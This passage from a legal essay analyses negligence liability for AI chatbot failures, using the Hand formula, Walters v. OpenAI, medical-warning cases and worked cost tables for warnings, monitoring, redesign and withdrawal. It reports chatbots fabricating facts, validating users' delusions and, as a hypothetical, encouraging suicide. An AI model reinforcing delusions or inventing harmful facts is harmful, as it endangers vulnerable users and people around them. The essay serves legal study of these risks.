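One of her reasons was that Walters had not shown negligence. He had offered no evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistaken output, however careful it was, and that this "is not a negligence standard". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages.

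Her reasoning fits the Hand formula. Knowing about a failure helps establish that P is above zero, but a plaintiff must also identify something the defendant should have done about it. Walters might have argued, for example, that OpenAI should have trained the model to keep refusing once it had said it could not open the link. He would then have needed evidence of how many false summaries the training would have prevented and how many useful answers it would have blocked.

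OpenAI offered evidence about the burden of precautions in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Its expert, Jules White, said that checking the accuracy of replies as the model wrote them was not technically feasible. He added that any attempt to intervene in real time would undercut the main benefit of such a model, which is producing new text in seconds. This evidence came from one side and concerned GPT-3.5 without internet access. A later defendant whose product can search the web would have more trouble arguing that checking is impossible.

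The ruling has limited weight as a precedent for injury claims:

- It came from a state trial court in a defamation case, where the standard was the care of a reasonable publisher.
- Walters did not rebut White's evidence that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations.
- Riehl did not believe the false summary, and within about 90 minutes he had confirmed that it was wrong.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.
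- The judge also treated him as a public figure, who has to prove more than negligence.

According to Eric Goldman's blog, judging OpenAI by the standards of its industry is also a problem because the company is so dominant that it largely sets those standards, and so will probably always meet them. However, following common practice is not a complete defence. In an 1843 case that Hand reviewed in *Carroll Towing*, a schooner's owners were held liable for leaving nobody aboard, although that was the custom in the harbour.

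Ramakrishnan would make it easier for some plaintiffs to prove breach. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer negligence from that behaviour alone. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Without such a rule, a plaintiff would probably need an expert on precautions as well as one on failure rates.

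### Rights and the distribution of risk

Some legal philosophers reject this kind of weighing. On accounts that draw on Kant, people are free and equal, and nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent just because avoiding it would be expensive. Jaeger explains that the burden of a precaution is irrelevant on the strictest of these views and has some role on softer ones.

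This approach does not always favour plaintiffs. On the assumed figures, a user with 10,000 turns has a 0.03% chance of injury. If that is too small to count as significant, the developer has wronged nobody, although it expects 300 injuries. But if all the risk falls on 1% of users, each of them has about a 3% chance of injury, and on the strictest view the developer must protect them whatever it costs. A defender of the Hand formula can reply that somebody still has to decide which risks are significant, and that strict safeguards burden other users, who also have rights.

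In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (2026), Atiq tries to keep the formula while answering part of the objection. He objects to adding up many tiny burdens until they outweigh a grave danger to a few people. He would first compare the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person, and compare the totals only if those two are roughly on a par.

Atiq's best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a car that could explode after a collision. Ford argued that an $11 safety feature on each car would have cost $137 million in total and saved only $49.5 million, but the jury found the company negligent. Atiq thinks his approach explains the verdict, because $11 is trivial compared with one person's risk of burning to death. In a case about cigarette lighters that were not childproof, both the total and the individual comparisons favoured the plaintiff. Childproofing would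 have cost $50 million and avoided $200 million to $270 million in damages, and it would have added only cents to the price of each lighter.

Atiq's method strengthens the case for the safeguard in the worked example. Even if a million users pay its full $50 million cost, that comes to $50 each. If 1% of them face all the risk, halving that risk is worth $15,000 a year to each of those people.

The result is less clear for the small company with 100 million turns. If it has 10,000 equally active users, the safeguard costs $5,000 per user, while each of the 100 vulnerable users again benefits by $15,000. If those figures are close enough to be on a par, the result depends on total costs and benefits, and the safeguard is not required. Otherwise, Atiq's method favours the safeguard, although the ordinary formula would reject it.

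Atiq acknowledges other criticisms that his version does not answer. The formula puts a price on life and health, and it ignores differences in people's incomes and aversion to risk.

### What juries do

Another objection is that courts rarely decide cases this way. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that academics invented the cost-benefit test, and that it matches neither what courts do nor what ordinary people mean by negligence. Zipursky (2007), in *Sleight of Hand*, accepts that people sensibly consider the cost of a precaution and the likelihood and size of an injury, but denies that the formula therefore defines due care.

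Jurors usually don't hear of the formula. Gilles (2001) points out in *On Determining Negligence* that standard instructions tell jurors to apply the reasonable-person standard but don't define it, although appellate courts often describe negligence in terms of costs and benefits. California's instruction, for example, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

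Jaeger tested how people apply such a standard. In five experiments, 1,046 participants read short negligence cases that included B, P and L in plain language, and then judged the defendant's conduct. Participants judged the conduct more unreasonable when the precaution would have been worth its cost, as the formula predicts. But they also judged it more unreasonable when the probability of harm was higher, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This effect of probability persisted when Jaeger told participants what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

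The probability of harm may therefore matter more to a jury than the formula implies. Jurors may react differently to "3 in 100 million" and "300 people a year", so each side should be ready to convert the other's figure. Jaeger cautions that more work is needed to connect these short written cases with legal practice.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis reply that it matters even if jurors never see the algebra. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) presents it as the main constraint on juries' decisions about breach. On this view, a plaintiff needs the calculation to persuade a judge to send the case to a jury or let a verdict stand. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), the Seventh Circuit said that jurors have to rely on rough judgments because lawyers rarely give them the numbers. Published failure rates for AI systems supply one of those numbers, but not the chance of injury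 or the cost of a safeguard.

### Very large losses

The formula is hardest to use for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a simulation will probably miss such a rare failure. If the loss could be hundreds of billions of dollars, a small change in a guessed probability changes the expected loss by more than most safeguards cost.

Even knowing the probability would not solve the problem of a loss larger than the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan gives an example with three safety programmes and a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion loss. Without any programme, the chance of catastrophe is 2%.

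| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance | Added cost over the previous level | Added reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step is worth its cost, so due care requires the comprehensive programme. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, the basic programme would cost it $10 million plus a 1% chance of losing everything, for an expected total of $60 million. The advanced programme would cost $75 million by the same calculation, so a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic one.

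Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive, because a developer that takes reasonable care can escape liability. If courts required only the advanced programme, the developer would choose to comply, at a cost of $50 million. But if they required the comprehensive programme, as the formula implies, complying would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better financially to spend $10 million on the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

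This supports van der Merwe and colleagues' view that tort law cannot give a company enough financial reason to prevent harms larger than its own worth. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider such liability unfair or socially undesirable. They recommend regulation to make up for these limits.

A plaintiff who survives a smaller disaster, or sues over one the company can pay for, still has to prove breach. The break-even method can help even when nobody can estimate P confidently. A $50 million safeguard that halves the chance of a $200 billion loss is required if that chance is above 1 in 2,000. If one expert put the chance at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, the safeguard would be required on either estimate.

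## What a rare but well-documented failure requires

GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in about one in 19,000 of the replies that OpenAI sampled. In a case about such a reply, the defendant will stress that the failure is rare, while the plaintiff will stress that OpenAI had identified it and published its rate. Both are right, but their arguments bear on different parts of the negligence claim.

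### What documentation adds

Documentation of a failure removes the defence of ignorance, and can do so even after release. *After The Sale*, an article on New Jersey law by the law firm Riker Danzig, quotes the state's Supreme Court in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*. The court said that actual or constructive knowledge a manufacturer acquires later may oblige it to take reasonable steps to notify purchasers.

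Measurement also narrows the uncertainty about P, which can help either side. OpenAI's rate for delusional beliefs, 5.2 per 100,000, is based on about 36 flagged replies, so its 95% interval is roughly 3.8 to 7.2. Suppose that before measuring, a developer had thought rates of 1, 10 and 100 per 100,000 equally likely. Their average is 37, seven times the measured rate, so a safeguard that was justified before the measurement might not be justified after it. The interval covers only the failure rate, not how many users act on such replies or come to harm.

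Documentation often makes care cheaper as well, because the developer learns what triggers the failure and what prevents it. In the earlier example of 10 billion turns a year and an average loss of $1 million per injury, a safeguard that cost half a cent per turn and halved the injuries was due when the chance of injury per turn was above 1 in 100 million. Suppose that the safeguard is a second model that checks every reply, and that research shows many of the injuries follow conversations with recognisable signs of delusion, which make up 1% of turns. Checking only those would cost $500,000, and if it prevented a quarter of all injuries, the break-even chance would be

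$500,000 / (0.25 × $1 million × 10 billion) = 1 in 5 billion

The law would then require protection against a risk fifty times smaller. The developer would be in much the same position as the ship's crew in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, who could have removed a small risk at almost no cost.

None of this raises P, because a user is no more likely to encounter a failure after ten laboratories have reproduced it. Knowing about a rare risk also does not prove carelessness. The club in *Bolton v Stone* knew that balls sometimes reached the road, and it still won.

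### Rare risks in medicine

Courts have dealt with rare, published risks for decades in cases about doctors and drugs. *Rogers v. Whitaker*, decided by the High Court of Australia in 1992, concerned a surgeon who operated on Maree Whitaker's right eye, which had been almost blind since an injury at age nine. He operated competently, but she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, and lost her sight in that eye too. The condition followed about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more often after an injury like hers, and did not always cause blindness.

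The surgeon had not mentioned this complication. Others were more common, but only this one could leave the patient blind in both eyes. She had questioned him "incessantly" about what might go wrong and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during the operation, but she never specifically asked whether surgery on one eye could affect the other.

The court decided for her. It held that a doctor must warn of a material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Some reputable surgeons testified that they would not have warned her. The court treated their evidence as useful but not decisive because, although choosing a treatment takes medical skill, the patient decides which risks to accept.

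The UK Supreme Court adopted substantially the same test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, and diabetic women tend to have larger babies. Her obstetrician did not tell her that 9–10% of vaginal births to diabetic mothers involve shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. Her son's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy and a damaged arm.

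The judges put the risk of the nerve injury that damages the arm at about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord at less than 0.1%. They first present these as shares of dystocia cases. On that reading, the chance of the nerve injury in a vaginal birth was only about

0.095 × 0.002 ≈ 0.02%, or one in 5,000

The Scottish courts had rejected the claim because a grave injury was so unlikely. The Supreme Court considered the almost one-in-ten risk of dystocia itself, which was dangerous for the mother too. It also said that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it depends on the nature of the harm, the patient's circumstances and the alternatives. *Montgomery* is therefore good authority against a numerical threshold, but weaker authority for disclosing very small risks, since the risk the doctor should have disclosed was not small.

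The risk in the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968) was at least 70 times smaller than the one in *Rogers*. In March 1963, Glynn Davis, 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in Montana. Within 30 days he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Six months before the clinic, the US Surgeon General had announced that the vaccine appeared to cause fewer than one case of polio per million doses, mainly in adults. Wyeth put this information in a leaflet with each bottle of 100 doses. The pharmacist giving the vaccine did not read the leaflet, and the clinic's posters mentioned no danger.

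Wyeth argued that a vaccine risk of less than one in a million was too small to require a warning. The Ninth Circuit rejected this "purely statistical" approach and required a warning whenever the size and seriousness of the risk, compared with the benefit, called for a "true choice judgment". It ordered a new trial, in which a jury would still have to decide whether the vaccine caused Davis's illness. The court applied strict liability, but the duty to warn depended on what Wyeth knew, so the reasoning is also useful in negligence.

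The court thought the choice was close because officials expected about 0.9 cases of natural polio per million people aged over 20, roughly the same as the vaccine's risk. David Friedman criticises this comparison in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?* The 0.9 figure covers only the 1962 season, but a vaccine can protect someone for years. Over 20 such seasons, the natural risk would be about 18 per million. The period matters because the court accepted that some risks are trifling compared with the benefit and need no warning. Anyone comparing a chatbot's risks with those of doing without it should likewise use the same period for both.

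### Why warnings are due at lower probabilities

A warning usually imposes little burden, and it leaves the product available to everyone who accepts the risk. A redesign may make the product worse for all its users, and withdrawal takes it away from people it would have helped. The Hand formula therefore requires a warning at a much lower probability of failure than a redesign or withdrawal.

The polio vaccine is an example. For 1962, officials expected 7.6 cases of paralytic polio per million people under 20, while the vaccine posed almost no risk to children. Withdrawing it would have spared adults the vaccine's risk but exposed children to the greater risk of polio. The officials instead recommended telling the public about the vaccine's risk and limiting mass campaigns with this type of vaccine to children. Adults at high risk of polio, such as those in epidemic areas, could still receive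 it.

The medical cases also rest on a patient's right to decide, which the formula leaves out. Montgomery's obstetrician did not mention the risk because she expected most women who knew of it to choose a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. Even if she was right about the medicine, she had to explain the risk and let her patient choose.

### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

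A patient decides about one operation after talking to someone who knows her medical history, whereas a chatbot user may see the same warning about possible mistakes thousands of times. The UK Supreme Court said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding a signature. By that standard, neither a general disclaimer nor a 200-page safety report does much to inform someone of a particular danger.

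*Davis* is the closer comparison, because a company was distributing a standard product to the public. A manufacturer of prescription drugs can usually rely on the doctor to pass on its warnings, but no doctor advised the people at the clinic. LSU Law Center's *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations* describes *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), in which a nurse read the leaflet but did not warn the patient. The Fifth Circuit followed *Davis*. An AI developer that warns only its business customers may likewise be unable to rely on them if it knows that they do not pass the warnings on to their users.

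OpenAI's one in 19,000 is the chance of a bad reply, while the one in 14,000 in *Rogers* is the chance of a medical complication, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. On the assumed figures used earlier, the chance of injury is only 3 in 100 million per turn, but about one in 3,300 for someone with 10,000 turns in a year. That is more than four times the risk in *Rogers*. A defendant can therefore make the risk look smaller by comparing a single turn, rather than a year of use, with a whole operation.

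Warnings also have limits that matter more for chatbots than for surgery. Someone who is losing touch with reality may not believe a warning, especially if the chatbot then agrees with the delusion. And a warning to the user does not protect a relative whom the user attacks.

A chatbot's developer has one advantage over a vaccine manufacturer. Its software can detect some signs of danger during a conversation and respond to them, much as the surgeon in *Rogers* should have responded to his patient's questions.

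A plaintiff must also show that a proper warning would have changed the outcome. Ramakrishnan explains that courts often ease this burden with a "heeding presumption", which lets a plaintiff reach the jury with fairly weak evidence that they would have followed the warning. If the user had delusions, the defendant would have a good argument that the user would not have followed it, but that argument would also undermine any claim that a disclaimer was enough.

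### From warning to withdrawal

*Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, describes a manufacturer's duty as a "continuum" in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes. The duty ranges from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to taking the product off the market. For an AI system, monitoring, limits on the risky use and redesign fall between warning and withdrawal.

The table applies the Hand formula to each step, again with 10 billion turns and a loss of $1 million per injury. The costs and effects are assumptions, and each row applies to a developer that has already taken the steps above it.

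| Response | Added cost per year | Injuries prevented in total | Due if the chance of injury per turn is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | $1 million | 5% | 1 in 500 million |
| Monitoring | $5 million | 15% | 1 in 200 million |
| Limits on the risky use | $30 million | 45% | 1 in 100 million |
| Redesign | $150 million | 75% | 1 in 20 million |
| Withdrawal | $1 billion | 100% | 1 in 2.5 million |

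At the assumed chance of 3 in 100 million, or about 1 in 33 million, the developer owes its users every precaution down to the limits, but not the redesign. The redesign would cost $150 million and, after the cheaper steps, prevent only 90 more injuries. On its own, it would prevent 225 of the 300 expected injuries and look worthwhile, so a plaintiff who proposes a redesign should expect the defendant to point to whatever cheaper measures it had already adopted. If the average loss were $5 million, every threshold would be one-fifth as high, and the developer would owe the redesign too.

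The evidence needed also changes from step to step. For a specific warning, a plaintiff needs proof that a serious harm occurs and some idea of when, but not a precise rate. The main legal obstacle arises if the danger emerges only after sale. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) lists the Restatement's conditions for such a warning:

- the seller knows that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
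- it can identify the users, who would otherwise be unaware of the risk;
- it can communicate the warning effectively;
- the burden of warning does not outweigh the risk.

A developer can easily reach users through the chatbot, so a defendant's best argument is that a rare failure is not a "substantial" risk. The plaintiff can reply that the developer supplies the service again with each conversation, so a warning given today comes before today's use.

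Monitoring makes most sense when a failure is severe and its rate is uncertain or likely to change. Before the United States licensed the polio vaccine, researchers tested it on 700,000 to a million people. If the risk was one in a million, a test on a million people would still have had a 37% chance of finding no cases. Only experience after release could reveal the danger, as with many AI failures.

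A plaintiff who argues that use should have been limited needs evidence that the danger is concentrated among particular people or activities, as it was among adults who took the vaccine. A plaintiff who argues for a redesign needs evidence that the change works without causing too much harm elsewhere.

The threshold is highest for withdrawing a product. In *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania summarised *Lance* as covering a drug so dangerous "that it should not be taken by anyone". A useful general-purpose model that rarely fails will hardly ever meet that description, unless the possible loss is catastrophic. A single faulty update might meet it, because users can go back to the previous version.

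### Invented facts and validated delusions

Fabricated facts are common by comparison. At GPT-5.4's measured rate of 322 per 100,000, 10 billion replies would contain about 32 million. Most would do little damage. If the average loss were 10 cents, the total would be $3.2 million. But if one in 10,000 led to a wrong dose or an equally serious error, and each of those cost $50,000, they would add about $160 million.

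Nearly all the expected loss would then come from a small minority of serious errors, so precautions should concentrate on those. A general disclaimer may be enough when the model gives a pharmacy's closing time, but when it gives a dose of medicine, the developer might owe a specific warning and a rule that the model must check a reliable source before answering. Monitoring takes little work because a random sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 32 fabricated facts, although finding the dangerous ones would take a larger sample of medical questions.

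Training the model to abstain more often across all subjects is harder to justify, because the model would also withhold many correct answers. The case for withdrawing the model is weak, and a similar argument failed in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

Validation of delusions is about one-sixtieth as common as fabricated facts, at 5.2 per 100,000 replies. Ten billion replies would still include about 520,000 cases. If one case in 5,000 led to an injury, with an average loss of $5 million, the expected loss would be about $520 million, more than three times the total for fabricated facts. The injury rate and average loss are assumed here too, but they show how the rarer failure can require more care.

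A disclaimer would do little here. Monitoring is more useful, provided the developer examines whole conversations, because a delusion can build up over many replies. The developer could also move conversations with signs of psychosis to a safer model, which OpenAI said in October 2025 it had begun to do. Some false alarms are unavoidable, so switching models is easier to justify than closing the user's account.

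Redesign also appears to work, since GPT-5 Instant's rate of unacceptable replies in difficult conversations of this kind fell by more than 90% between its August and October 2025 versions. Someone injured in September could argue that a large improvement was feasible, but would still have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have made it sooner.

Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries infer negligence from a model's clearly flawed behaviour, which would make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. He would apply this where a model validates a user's clearly delusional belief that someone close to them is planning to kill them. The failure rate would then matter mainly to the defence, as evidence that the developer had taken care. The inference would be much less likely to apply where a chatbot invents a closing time, since few users expect a chatbot never to make a mistake.

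### The incentive not to look

A developer that publishes its failure rates gives plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. Ramakrishnan points out that such evidence can expose a company to punitive damages as well as compensation. This gives developers a reason not to look for failures. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, although he notes that California and New York now require safety protocols against some catastrophic risks.

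The incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can run a copy privately, and a victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. If the company runs the model itself, it can keep logs. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly offsets the incentive to publish the weights, because a jury may hold the riskier form of release against the developer. He doubts that strict liability would help much, since proof of bad conduct would still increase the damages.

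A simple example shows when ignorance pays. Suppose that a failure will cause 100 injuries at $1 million each, and that plaintiffs win 20% of cases against a developer that never tested for it. Its expected bill is $20 million. If it tests for $1 million and adopts a $30 million safeguard that halves the injuries, and plaintiffs then win only 10% of cases, the total is

$1 million + $30 million + (50 × 0.1 × $1 million) = $36 million

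Testing and fixing the problem would cost $31 million and prevent $50 million of harm, but the developer saves money by not testing. If plaintiffs won 40% of cases against developers that had not tested, the developer's cost of not testing would rise to $40 million, and testing would be cheaper.

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as a breach in itself, since reasonable care can include finding out how dangerous a product is. Rane would go further and impose an affirmative duty on the makers of closed models to investigate thoroughly how those models behave, document their efforts to correct that behaviour and explain the results to outsiders. She considers a simple warning label "vastly insufficient" for such complex systems.

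The difficulty for a plaintiff who complains of missing tests is proving causation. The plaintiff must show that testing would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have delayed the release. Gabriel Weil argues that this may be hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the burden when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, the Second Circuit allowed an inference of causation when a negligent act had increased the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened.

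Ramakrishnan and Rane also propose direct incentives for disclosure. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate harms, disclose them or hire independent investigators. He doubts that this would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check the testing before anyone gets hurt. Rane suggests legal protection for developers that voluntarily disclose safety problems, in some cases including safe harbours, which shield a company from liability if it meets set conditions. A safe harbour should require a reasonable response as well as disclosure, because otherwise a company could publish the rate of a dangerous failure, do nothing about it and still be protected.

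OpenAI and Anthropic publish many tests of how their models could go wrong, though they choose which results to release and sometimes omit the rates that a court would need. Rane therefore overstates the secrecy when she writes that the main developers reveal no such tests. Testing can also help a defendant. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents allege that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to a week. In a filing that Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI answers that the model passed thorough testing, including tests concerning users' mental health. OpenAI will probably have to produce the tests and their results if it relies on that answer at trial.
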